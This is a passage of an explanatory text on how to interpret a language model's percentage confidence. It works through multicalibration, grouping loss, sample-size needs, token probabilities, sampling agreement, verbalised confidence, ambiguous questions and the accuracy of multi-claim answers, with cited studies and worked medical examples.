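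Multicalibration requires a single displayed figure that is correct for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, adapted it from research on fairness to language models. They give the example of a system that answers questions about the capitals of US states and also supplies citations for theorems. It could be underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the citations and still be perfectly calibrated on average. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring

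P(correct | stated confidence = *p*, question in *g*) = *p*, for every *p* and every group *g* on the list.

The correction procedure resembles Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein's method for reconciling two models, but uses a list of groups instead of a second model. To illustrate it with the previous section's invented figures, suppose 900 of 1,000 medical answers marked 90% were right, including 140 of the 200 about combining medicines, 95 of the 100 about children, and 4 of the 5 about both. The groups on the list are all medical questions, those about combining medicines, and those about children.

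1. For every group and confidence level, square the gap between the confidence and the success rate, and multiply by the share of all answers involved. The result is 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008 for combining medicines, 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025 for children and 0 for all medical questions.
2. Correct the largest of these. The 200 answers about combining medicines move from 90% to 70%.
3. Calculate again. Of the 800 answers still marked 90%, 760 are right, so the group of all medical questions now has a gap of 5 points at this level. These answers move to 95%.
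4. Stop when the remaining errors in every group are within a chosen tolerance. Among the answers about children, 91 of the 95 now marked 95% are right, as are 4 of the 5 now marked 70%. These gaps involve too few answers to matter at most tolerances.

The parent now sees 70%. Multicalibration produces a figure that is accurate for medical answers marked 70% and for answers about combining medicines marked 70%, and within tolerance for answers about children. Unlike the two formulas in the previous section, it doesn't estimate the success rate where these classes overlap. The parent no longer has to choose the right class, which is an advance on the reference class problem.

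The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. Questions about combining medicines for children, where two groups overlap, get their own guarantee only if someone lists them as a group, and the same is true of questions about patients with asthma or any other group that might matter. The guarantee is also looser for rare groups. Detommaso and colleagues allow each group an average squared gap of α, the tolerance, divided by the group's share of all questions. With α = 0.001, a group that makes up a tenth of the questions may have a typical gap of 10 points, and a group that makes up a hundredth may have one of about 32.

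Detommaso and colleagues make the list of groups either by clustering the embeddings of the prompts or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. People can understand the groups the second method produces, but answering the extra questions takes time and computation for every new prompt, because the system has to work out which groups the prompt belongs to before it can display a percentage.

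The procedure is guaranteed to finish, since each correction lowers the Brier score, but in practice it can fit random variation in small groups. To avoid this, the researchers' version corrects all the answers above or below a certain confidence together, so each correction uses more data, and it fits a curve instead of shifting every confidence figure by the same amount. It also stops early if the error on a separate set of answers no longer falls, or if the next correction would involve too few answers.

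They tested it with four language models on six benchmarks. For MMLU, they also measured calibration by subject. The table gives the typical gap in percentage points for some subjects, converted from the paper's average squared errors.

| Subject | No correction | One curve for all questions | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Law | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Security | 39 | 19 | 15 |
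| Religion | 30 | 26 | 25 |
| Miscellaneous | 16 | 18 | 17 |

Multicalibration greatly improved most of the uncorrected scores, but a single curve fitted to all questions, with no groups, did nearly as well in most subjects. Using groups improved the score by about 4 more points for security and by 1 point or less in the other rows, so much of the problem in this experiment was overall miscalibration. Groups help most when a model is overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others, as in the example with the capitals and citations. If it is about equally overconfident in every subject, one correction is enough.

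The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration set. If the list contains geography and medicine, a change in their proportions doesn't break the guarantee, because the figures are right within each. But a change in the kinds of medical questions people ask can still make the figure for medicine wrong, for example if a newly approved drug leads to thousands of questions that no tester thought of.

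### Errors that cancel inside a group

Checking a list of groups can only find the errors that the list is able to reveal. Grouping loss is a measure of how much the true chances of being correct vary among answers with the same stated confidence. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, were the first to study it in models that generate text. It comes from splitting the Brier score into three parts:

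Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the success rate at that confidence. Grouping loss is the average squared gap between that success rate and each answer's own chance of being correct. Irreducible loss is whatever uncertainty remains even if one knows each answer's own chance. For the system that marks everything 90% on the 80/20 mix, if all geography answers are alike and all medical answers are alike, the parts are:

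- a calibration loss of 0, because 90% of all answers are right;
- a grouping loss of 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.01;
- an irreducible loss of 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.08.

They add up to 0.09, the system's Brier score. Suppose three quarters of the medical questions are about adults, with a success rate of 80%, and a quarter are about children, with a rate of 40%. The overall medical rate is still 70% and the Brier score is still 0.09, but the grouping loss rises to 0.016 and the irreducible loss falls to 0.074. Each further distinction that affects the success rate moves more of the score from irreducible loss to grouping loss, so an estimate of grouping loss based on any particular set of groups is a minimum. If each answer were its own group, all of the irreducible loss would become grouping loss, because each answer is already right or wrong.

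Chen and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, for the birth dates of 5,000 people. They scored each answer by a form of sampling agreement, based on how much repeated answers contradicted it. The calibration curve for all 5,000 people was close to the diagonal. But calibration was better for famous people than for obscure ones, with fame measured roughly by how many Wikipedia pages link to a person. The differences by nationality were larger. Calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

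The estimated grouping loss for these answers was still small, at 0.0021. Like the calibration error, it is an average over all the questions, so it can stay low even when calibration is poor for a small group. A developer who wanted to protect Indian and Chinese users would have to look directly at the calibration curves for each of those groups.

Correcting the average didn't reliably help. On questions about who composed a piece of music, ordinary calibration reduced Mistral-7B's calibration loss from 0.0384 to 0.0018, but the estimated grouping loss rose from 0.0095 to 0.0114. Chen and colleagues then used a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of tests, to find eight groups with similar errors, and calibrated each group separately. This reduced the estimated grouping loss to about zero. The method helped with factual questions about people, places and things, but had no advantage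 on two sets of open-ended questions, one of them medical.

Current models know far more about obscure people, so this experiment is now mainly of historical interest and can't show how they are calibrated by nationality. The broader finding has held up on other models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, examined twelve language models on four benchmarks and found that errors in opposite directions often cancel in the overall curve. The extent varied a lot, with some models miscalibrated in much the same way across an entire benchmark and others having distinct regions of overconfidence and underconfidence.

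Their method needs no list of groups. For each checked answer, they subtract the stated confidence from the outcome (1 or 0, as in the Brier score). A right answer marked 90% gives 0.1 and a wrong one gives −0.9. A single difference is little evidence, but the average over many similar questions shows whether the model is overconfident on those questions. In the geography and medicine example, the average is +0.05 for geography, −0.2 for medicine, and 0 for the 80/20 mix. The researchers train a program to place questions with similar differences close together, then average the differences over each question's neighbours.

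Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tried this on 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters, where they knew the true error. One cluster was calibrated, and the other two were miscalibrated in opposite directions, so that a stated 70% meant a true 86% in one and 46% in the other. The overall curve looked almost perfect. The method had no information about the clusters, but its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors. The main danger is that it could put every question in its own neighbourhood and treat luck as a pattern. To prevent this, they penalise neighbourhoods that contain too few answers, which gives up some detail to get more data, as an insurer does when it groups customers.

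The errors that cancel need not be related to the subject of the question. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, started with confidence scores that were already multicalibrated by topic for answers from Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Among answers about computer security with a confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were right, so calibration by topic seemed to have worked. The researchers then separated the answers by whether the written reasoning had considered several plausible answers.

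| Reasoning | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Did not | 76.4% | 90.6% |

Judging from these figures, about four in ten of the answers were in the first row. An answer marked "76%" had an even chance of being wrong if it was in that row, and less than one chance in ten otherwise.

Fedorova and colleagues had a language model label each piece of reasoning, for example by whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step, and added these labels to the list of groups. This lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0% on four benchmarks compared with using topics alone, while calibration by topic stayed about the same. Using only the reasoning groups, without topics, also gave better calibration by topic than a single correction for all answers. This suggests that the right classes for a chatbot's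 confidence may depend on how it arrived at the answer as well as on what the user asked. It also complicates the similar-questions reading of 90%, since two users with near-identical questions could get answers from very different classes.

Fedorova and colleagues show that adding a group can reduce the Brier score only if the group carries information about errors that the existing groups miss. Adding a group for questions asked on a Tuesday, for example, would probably create more work without improving accuracy.

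### How many answers someone has to check

Every method here depends on answers that somebody has marked right or wrong, and narrow classes use them up quickly. If 45 of 50 checked answers are right, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.083

so the success rate is 90%, give or take about 8 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, and halving it takes four times as many. The last column shows the total for a developer who wants a separate rate for each of 100 groups at each of 10 confidence levels.

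| Checked answers per rate | Margin around 90% | Total for 100 groups and 10 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 points | 50,000 |
| 200 | 4 points | 200,000 |
| 3,500 | 1 point | 3,500,000 |

The five benchmarks in Manggala and colleagues' experiments contain 61,946 questions in total, so even the first row would use most of them. A pharmacist taking three minutes per answer would need 2,500 hours to check 50,000. The totals are also correct only if answers are spread evenly over groups and levels. If one question in a thousand is about a particular pair of medicines, a random sample needs about 50,000 questions to include 50 about that pair, and some of the answers to those 50 will not be marked 90%.

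Guaranteeing all the rates at once is more expensive still. The 8-point margin applies to one rate at a time, and among 1,000 such rates about 50 would fall outside their margins by chance. Manggala and colleagues prove a bound that covers every bin in every group together, whatever the true rates are:

ε = √( ln(2*N* / (*b*α)) / (2(*b* − 1)) ) + ν

ε is the largest gap in any bin, *N* is the number of checked answers, *b* is the minimum number per bin, α is the chance that the guarantee fails and ν allows for mistakes in the marking. With 20,000 answers, at least 50 per bin, a 10% chance of failure and perfect marking, the formula guarantees only that no displayed figure is off by more than about 30 percentage points. A developer with 1,000 bins would need about 500 answers in each, or half a million in total, to reduce this to 10 points. The bound is a worst case, and the typical gap should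 be much smaller.

Using a language model to mark the answers is cheaper but raises ν. In the paper's calculations, a guarantee of 15 points takes about 250 answers per bin with perfect marking, and more than 1,000 if the marking can distort the success rates by 10 points.

Overlapping groups need fewer checked answers than separate classes, because each answer counts towards several groups. Suppose a developer describes questions by ten yes-or-no properties, such as "about a child" and "about combining medicines". Treating every combination as a separate class gives 1,024 classes, which need 512,000 checked answers to put 50 at each of 10 confidence levels. If the developer instead groups questions by one property at a time, 1,000 checked answers are enough to put 50 at each level for each property, provided each property applies to half the questions and the answers spread evenly over the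 levels. However, these groups give no guarantee for combinations of properties, such as the one in the parent's question.

Testers could also write 50 new questions about the parent's pair of medicines for nine-year-olds, varying the child's weight, the dose and any other illnesses. The resulting rate would be much more relevant to the parent's case than any rate for medical questions in general, but it would still be an average over the weights, doses and illnesses the testers chose.

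## What the model's own number tracks

Recalibrating by kind of question replaces a system's own number with a measured success rate. Without this step, a developer can display only the system's own number, and what that number measures depends on whether it is a token probability, a sampling agreement or a verbalised confidence.

### Token probabilities and the training text

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which a program makes the model predict the next token of a text, over and over, and adjusts it after each attempt. The program penalises each prediction by −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that sentences about combining two medicines end in "safe" 70% of the time and in "dangerous" 30% of the time, and that nothing earlier in the sentence shows which it will be. A model that gives "safe" a probability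 of *q* has an average penalty of

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

which is 0.69 at *q* = 50%, 0.61 at 70% and 0.76 at 90%. The minimum is at exactly 70%, so pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in text like its training data.

A confidence level refers to the training distribution only when it is the probability of the next token. That probability estimates how often the token follows similar words in the training text. A 70% probability on "safe" is not the share of training documents that support the answer, or the rate at which writers who put "safe" were right. If three quarters of the people who write about a pair of medicines repeat the same mistake, a model that predicts their text perfectly will give the mistake a probability of 75%.

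Removing every false statement from the training text wouldn't fully solve this. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. It shows that a base model, which has only been through pretraining, must state some of these facts wrongly if its probabilities match the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument and gives an example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Roughly, because the text contains many birthdays, a model that imitates it will give a date even for someone whose birthday it hasn't learned, and will have little to distinguish the right date from the other 364.

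A token probability is easiest to interpret when one token is the whole answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. When its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave a similar probability, it was right 55% of the time. Both models are now old, but the results show that the same figure, obtained in the same way, can mean very different things for two models from one company.

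The probability of an exact reply falls as the reply gets longer. If a reply has 20 tokens and the model gave each of them a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole reply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. It also depends on phrasing, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different replies with the same content. A common way to correct for length is to take the geometric mean over the tokens, which brings the figure back to 90%. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) adjusted for length in this general way when scoring open-ended answers. But the mean measures how predictable the wording was, and a false sentence can have very predictable wording.

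### How later training changes the probabilities

After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. As with the biased coin, a model rewarded for right answers does best by always giving the likelier one. If "safe" is the right answer to 70% of the questions that the model cannot tell apart, this training raises the token probability of "safe" from 70% towards 100%, although the model has no more information about the medicines.

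OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer, made the model's probabilities less well calibrated than the base model's. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found the same when comparing the base and chat versions of an open model, Llama-2-70B.

Developers have since added training on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested models on mathematical reasoning before and after this training. Their calibration error was above 0.3 beforehand, mostly because of overconfidence, and the training raised their confidence and made them more overconfident. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which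 trains a model on example answers using the same kind of penalty as pretraining. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more, but supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar questions.

The same paper suggests why rewards alone don't repair the probabilities. It sampled 64 outputs for each question and looked at the probability of the final decision in each. The outputs didn't cover a range of confidence levels, so reinforcement learning had no well-calibrated examples to reinforce. Developers can add calibration to the training objective, but *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that recent methods of this kind still leave models overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question and reduce their reasoning performance. Lee and Lee propose a method that they say largely avoids this drop in performance.

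### Sampling agreement

Sampling agreement measures only how often a model gives the same answer, so a model that always makes the same error scores 100%. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original. A threshold on sampling agreement can't reject such an error without also rejecting every right answer, because no right answer can score higher.

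Kalai and colleagues give two examples that show when agreement between repeated answers is informative. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in 2025, for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, so low agreement would have been a useful warning. They also asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1, but the model always answered 2 or 3. One of these wrong answers must have come up at least five times, so sampling agreement was at least 50% even though every answer was wrong.

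The percentage also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. If a one-word answer has a probability of 70% at a temperature of 1 and the only alternative has 30%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the first figure to

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%

At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the more likely word, so the agreement is 100%. A developer could therefore raise the displayed confidence from 70% to 100% by changing this setting, without changing any of the displayed answers.

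Even so, agreement sometimes matches accuracy closely. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 experiments, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They tested models from four families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each question they sampled 50 replies at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, took the share of the largest group as the confidence, and checked whether that group's answer was right. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments, including models with a billion parameters or fewer.

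Nothing in pretraining asks for this directly, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation in three steps.

1. Suppose that 70% of a base model's replies agree on questions of some kind, but the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. Giving less probability to every wording of the majority answer would lower the pretraining penalty.
2. Pretraining should already have made any improvement of this sort that is easy for the model to learn.
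3. A model writes one token at a time, so it can make this adjustment only if it can predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token.

They prove that a model is calibrated if and only if no such improvement is possible. They support the other two steps with proofs of weaker claims and with experiments. In one experiment, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. The models whose distributions it predicted best were also the best calibrated.

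The explanation also predicts that agreement should fail when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the model often can't predict its conclusion from the question. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were badly calibrated and, surprisingly, underconfident. On school-level problems the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the replies. Models trained to follow instructions were often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the third, which was further trained to favour the better-rated of two replies and was significantly miscalibrated.

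Chatbots normally have this later training, and many reason in writing, so their developers can't rely on the result for base models. Even for a base model, the explanation applies only if the pretraining penalty can't easily be lowered further on the particular set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this plausible for a set that makes up a reasonably large part of the training distribution. Trivia questions may qualify, but questions about one pair of medicines for nine-year-olds are probably far too rare.

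### Credence and the spread of answers

Reading sampling agreement as a degree of belief requires a further assumption. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* distinguishes a model's credence from its generation distribution. The credence *c*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that *y* is the right answer to *x*, given what the model has learned. The generation distribution *g*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the model will produce *y* when asked *x*. The credence reflects uncertainty about the world, while the randomness in *g* comes from how the software picks tokens. Sampling measures *g*, so it measures *c* only if the two are equal. The paper calls this assumption sampling faithfulness and says most research on sampling makes it without stating it. The assumption fails for a model that always gives the answer with the highest credence, because such a model repeats the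 same answer however unsure it is.

The paper tests whether sampling agreement behaves as a credence should. It uses two-step questions, such as naming the mayor of the city where someone was born. Supplying the answer to the first step can't make the question harder, so a consistent credence would never fall. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the agreement among 16 replies fell in 31% of cases. Some of these falls must be due to chance, since two shares taken from 16 replies each can easily differ by 10 points, although the paper reports that many falls were substantial. The rest mean either that the model's credences are inconsistent or that sampling doesn't reveal them, and this test can't show which.

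Sampling agreement was still by far the most informative of the three scores the paper compared. On 1,500 hard factual questions, it typically differed from the observed frequency by 25 points, versus 78 for verbalised confidence and 70 for the probability the model gave to the word "True" when asked to check its answer.

### Verbalised confidence

With verbalised confidence, the developer usually states in the prompt which event the probability refers to. In one prompt, Tian and colleagues ask the model for its best guess "and the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". In Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the model sees its own answer again and chooses one of ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. Neither prompt names a reference class, so the model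 is being asked for the probability of a single event.

The percentage a model gives for its confidence is itself generated text. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model learns from its training data how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they express it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier research that reached a similar conclusion about phrases such as "I'm sure". On this view, the percentage reflects the training text, as the answer does. Percentages learned by imitation could still be useful, and counting how often the model is right at each stated percentage would show whether they are.

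Early results were encouraging. Tian and colleagues compared the confidence GPT-3.5 stated with how often ten sampled replies agreed. The table gives the calibration errors. For the last column, the model offered four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable one.

| Benchmark | Sampling agreement | Verbalised, one guess | Verbalised, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
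| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |

GPT-3.5's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy than its rate of repetition was, the opposite of the result for the Qwen model. So neither method is better in general, and a developer has to test the particular model and prompt.

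Considering several answers at once may help because they have to share the probability. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, the model rated one answer at a time. Its confidences for different answers to the same question should have added up to 100%, but the totals were off by about 500 percentage points on average. An error that large requires giving several incompatible answers a very high probability each.

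Small models often give nearly the same number every time. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to state their confidence as a percentage, and six stated 95% or more in over 87% of usable trials. Two models never gave a low figure in more than 500 trials. The paper found that the models contained confidence-related information about individual questions, but the stated figures did not reflect it.

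Saturation is especially misleading on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B, another small model, on ten-option exam questions, and the model got only 16% right. Its calibration error was 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.78 for verbalised confidence.

### Whether the number tracks correctness or commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what verbalised confidence predicts. The experiment had two phases.

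1. The model answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence in the answer. The prompts didn't mention what would happen next.
2. The model saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or to abstain and reply "I don't know".

Kumaran then used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, and committed answers from withheld ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, or a committed answer a higher rating than a withheld one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

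The experiment covered four benchmarks and eight models, four of which reasoned in writing before answering. Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format, the ratings' AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. For token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero. In the four models that didn't reason first, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better (0.62 to 0.80) than ratings on the ten-level scale did (0.53 to 0.65).

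Some of this gap could arise even if the ratings were estimates of correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever its rating is below 60%. The rating then predicts the decision perfectly but correctness only imperfectly, because some answers rated 80% are wrong. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49.

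Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence is better understood as readiness to commit to an answer than as an estimate of whether the answer is correct. The experiment doesn't quite settle that, because a poor estimate of correctness could drive both the rating and the decision. A pharmacist who wrongly believes an answer is right will also stand by it, and her stated confidence will match her decision more closely than the truth. For a user the two explanations have the same consequence, because the part of the rating that tracks the decision but not correctness gives no information about whether the answer is right.

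This suggests a seventh possible meaning of "90% confident", that the model would stand by this answer if it could withdraw it. The reading is only approximate because AUROC depends on the order of the ratings, not their size, so the result doesn't mean that a model commits to nine in ten of the answers it marks 90%.

The number is also some guide to correctness. Models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every combination of model and benchmark, so readiness to commit is somewhat related to being right. Among the models that reasoned before answering, the ratings separated right from wrong answers better than the token probabilities did in four of the seven cases where both were available. Kumaran's explanation is that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning, while the token probability covers only the final choice.

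### Numbers, words and "I don't know"

A model can also express uncertainty in words or by declining to answer, and these don't always agree with its numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) uses 450 short stories in which logic determines whether certainty is justified. For instance, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. Nobody can tell from this whether it is in the blue box, but if the story also ruled out the red box, the answer would certainly be yes.

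The researchers gave the stories to Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in three formats. In the 300 stories without a certain answer, it expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence and could write "is" or "might be", 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

The size of the difference depends partly on the scoring, which counted only a rating of 5 as certain and a 4 as uncertain. But the model did strongly favor a 5 even when that rating was wrong, giving the token an average probability of 95% in those cases. The researchers then amplified the internal features they had linked to expressions of uncertainty. This corrected 32 of the 34 errors in words and 30 of the 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of the 241 errors in ratings.

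The rating prompt is also ambiguous. It asks how confident the model is "about the answer to the yes/no question", but the model gives its rating without writing an answer first. A 5 could mean certainty that the pencil is in the blue box, that it isn't, or that the story doesn't say, and the last would be justified. The experiment can't distinguish these, so some of the 80% may come from ambiguity about what the rating refers to and not from overconfidence.

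In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that larger models expressed uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words. Their prompts asked for the probability that a stated guess was correct, so each number referred to a specific event. They also used factual questions and different models, so we can't tell which of these differences matters most. The Qwen3-4B result comes from a single small model with its reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show that numbers are always the worst format.

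### Questions with more than one meaning

A confidence level can also leave open which question the answer is correct for. Suppose the user with the blood pressure tablet asks about "a painkiller", and the right verdict is "safe" for paracetamol and "unsafe" for ibuprofen. The chance that an answer is right for a person who types this question is

P(correct) = Σ P(meaning *m*) × P(correct | meaning *m*)

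If 60% of the people who type it mean paracetamol and 40% mean ibuprofen, and "safe" has a 95% chance of being right for paracetamol and a 5% chance for ibuprofen, the overall chance that "safe" is right is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%. A chatbot that always assumes paracetamol might display 95%, which is correct for the question it answered, and its sampling agreement could be 100%. Only the 59% accounts for what users might have meant, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how often people mean each medicine.

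Nikas and colleagues illustrate the same problem with the question "Where is the bank?" A model may confidently answer about a financial institution and overlook riverbanks. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured this effect. Ambiguous questions got lower uncertainty scores than questions the models answered wrongly, because models often settled on one interpretation and repeated it. Token probabilities also failed to reflect the ambiguity, partly because a vague reply can fit several interpretations and still be very predictable. Verbalised confidence was a better indicator of ambiguity in some models.

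Whether a model can consider another meaning of a question depends on what it has learned. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example of a question about the *Jungle Book* films, where Scarlett Johansson is a right answer if the question is about the 2016 film. A model that has learned only about that film has no other answer to consider, and will treat the question as clear. Larger models tended to recognise more of the valid answers. Two chatbots could therefore give the same answer with different confidence because only one has learned a second interpretation.

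Nikas and colleagues located directions in models' internal activity that distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear rewrites of them. Asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, a model normally called the question unambiguous, but when the researchers pushed its activity along such a direction, it noted that several people have held the title. The word "current" already identifies one person, so the push made the model more doubtful but not more accurate. The researchers then fine-tuned models while discouraging changes unrelated to these directions, and calibration improved considerably, mainly because the models became less overconfident. Calibration here is measured against the answers that the testers accept. For an ambiguous question, the testers must also decide which meanings count, and if they list only paracetamol, a 95% for "safe" will pass the test.

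## One percentage for an answer with many claims

The 59% for "safe" in the last example applies to one claim, the verdict. The chatbot's full reply about the two medicines makes nine more, about things like timing and side effects. Ten claims is ordinary for a long answer. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) counts 4,956 claims in 500 long answers, or 9.9 per answer.

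Suppose each of the ten claims has a 90% chance of being right, and errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one claim doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. On average, nine of the ten claims are right, but the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The reply has exactly one error in 39% of cases and two or more in 26%. A chatbot could truthfully display either 90% or 35% under the reply, depending on whether the percentage is the chance that each claim is correct or the chance that the whole answer is.

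The difference grows with the length of the answer. The last column is the *n*th root of 0.9, where *n* is the number of claims.

| Claims in the answer | Chance that all are right, if each is 90% likely | What each claim needs for the whole answer to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 12% | 99.5% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 99.7% |

### When errors are linked

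Errors in one answer are often not independent. If the chatbot confuses the blood pressure tablet with another drug, most of its ten claims could be wrong. The table shows four ways 100 wrong claims could be spread over 100 answers of ten claims each. Claim accuracy is 90% in every row.

| How the errors fall | Answers that are entirely right |
|---|---|
| Ten answers are wrong in every claim | 90 |
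| Five answers are wrong in every claim, and the other errors are independent | about 55 |
| All errors are independent | about 35 |
| Every answer has exactly one wrong claim | 0 |

In general, if claim *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of being right, then

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) ≤ P(all claims right) ≤ min *p*ᵢ

The upper limit holds because the whole answer can't be more likely to be right than its least likely claim. The lower limit holds because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of each claim's chance of error. For ten claims at 90%, that sum is 100%, so the whole answer can have any probability from 0% to 90%. For ten claims at 99%, the range is 90% to 99%. So a developer who can show that each of ten claims is 99% likely to be right can promise at least 90% for the whole answer without knowing how the errors are linked.

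Finding out where a system falls in the range requires counting whole answers as well as claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. A chart from the same release, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, compares their error rates with those of two older models. The table converts these to success rates.

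| Model | Claims that are right | Answers with no major wrong claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5, fast | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| o3 | 87.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 79.4% |

For the GPT-5 reasoning model, "95%" would be accurate by either count. For o3, the two counts differ by more than 9 points. They also rank o3 and GPT-4o in opposite orders, since o3 made slightly fewer wrong claims but gave more answers with a major error. An o3 answer contained about nine claims, so if errors were independent, roughly 70% of its answers would have had at least one. Only 22% had a major error. The second column leaves out minor errors, which must explain part of the gap. Errors that cluster in the same answers may explain some of the rest, but the chart doesn't show how much each contributes.

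### Splitting an answer and checking the parts

Most scoring of long answers follows a method called FActScore, from 2023.

1. A program divides the text into sentences, and a language model breaks each sentence into claims.
2. The program retrieves evidence, such as passages from Wikipedia, and a model judges whether the evidence supports each claim.
3. The score is the percentage of claims with support.

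A score of 90% then means that 90% of the answer's claims are correct, which is also how some users read a percentage under an answer. Researchers can instead attach a confidence level to each claim and compare it with the verdict on that claim.

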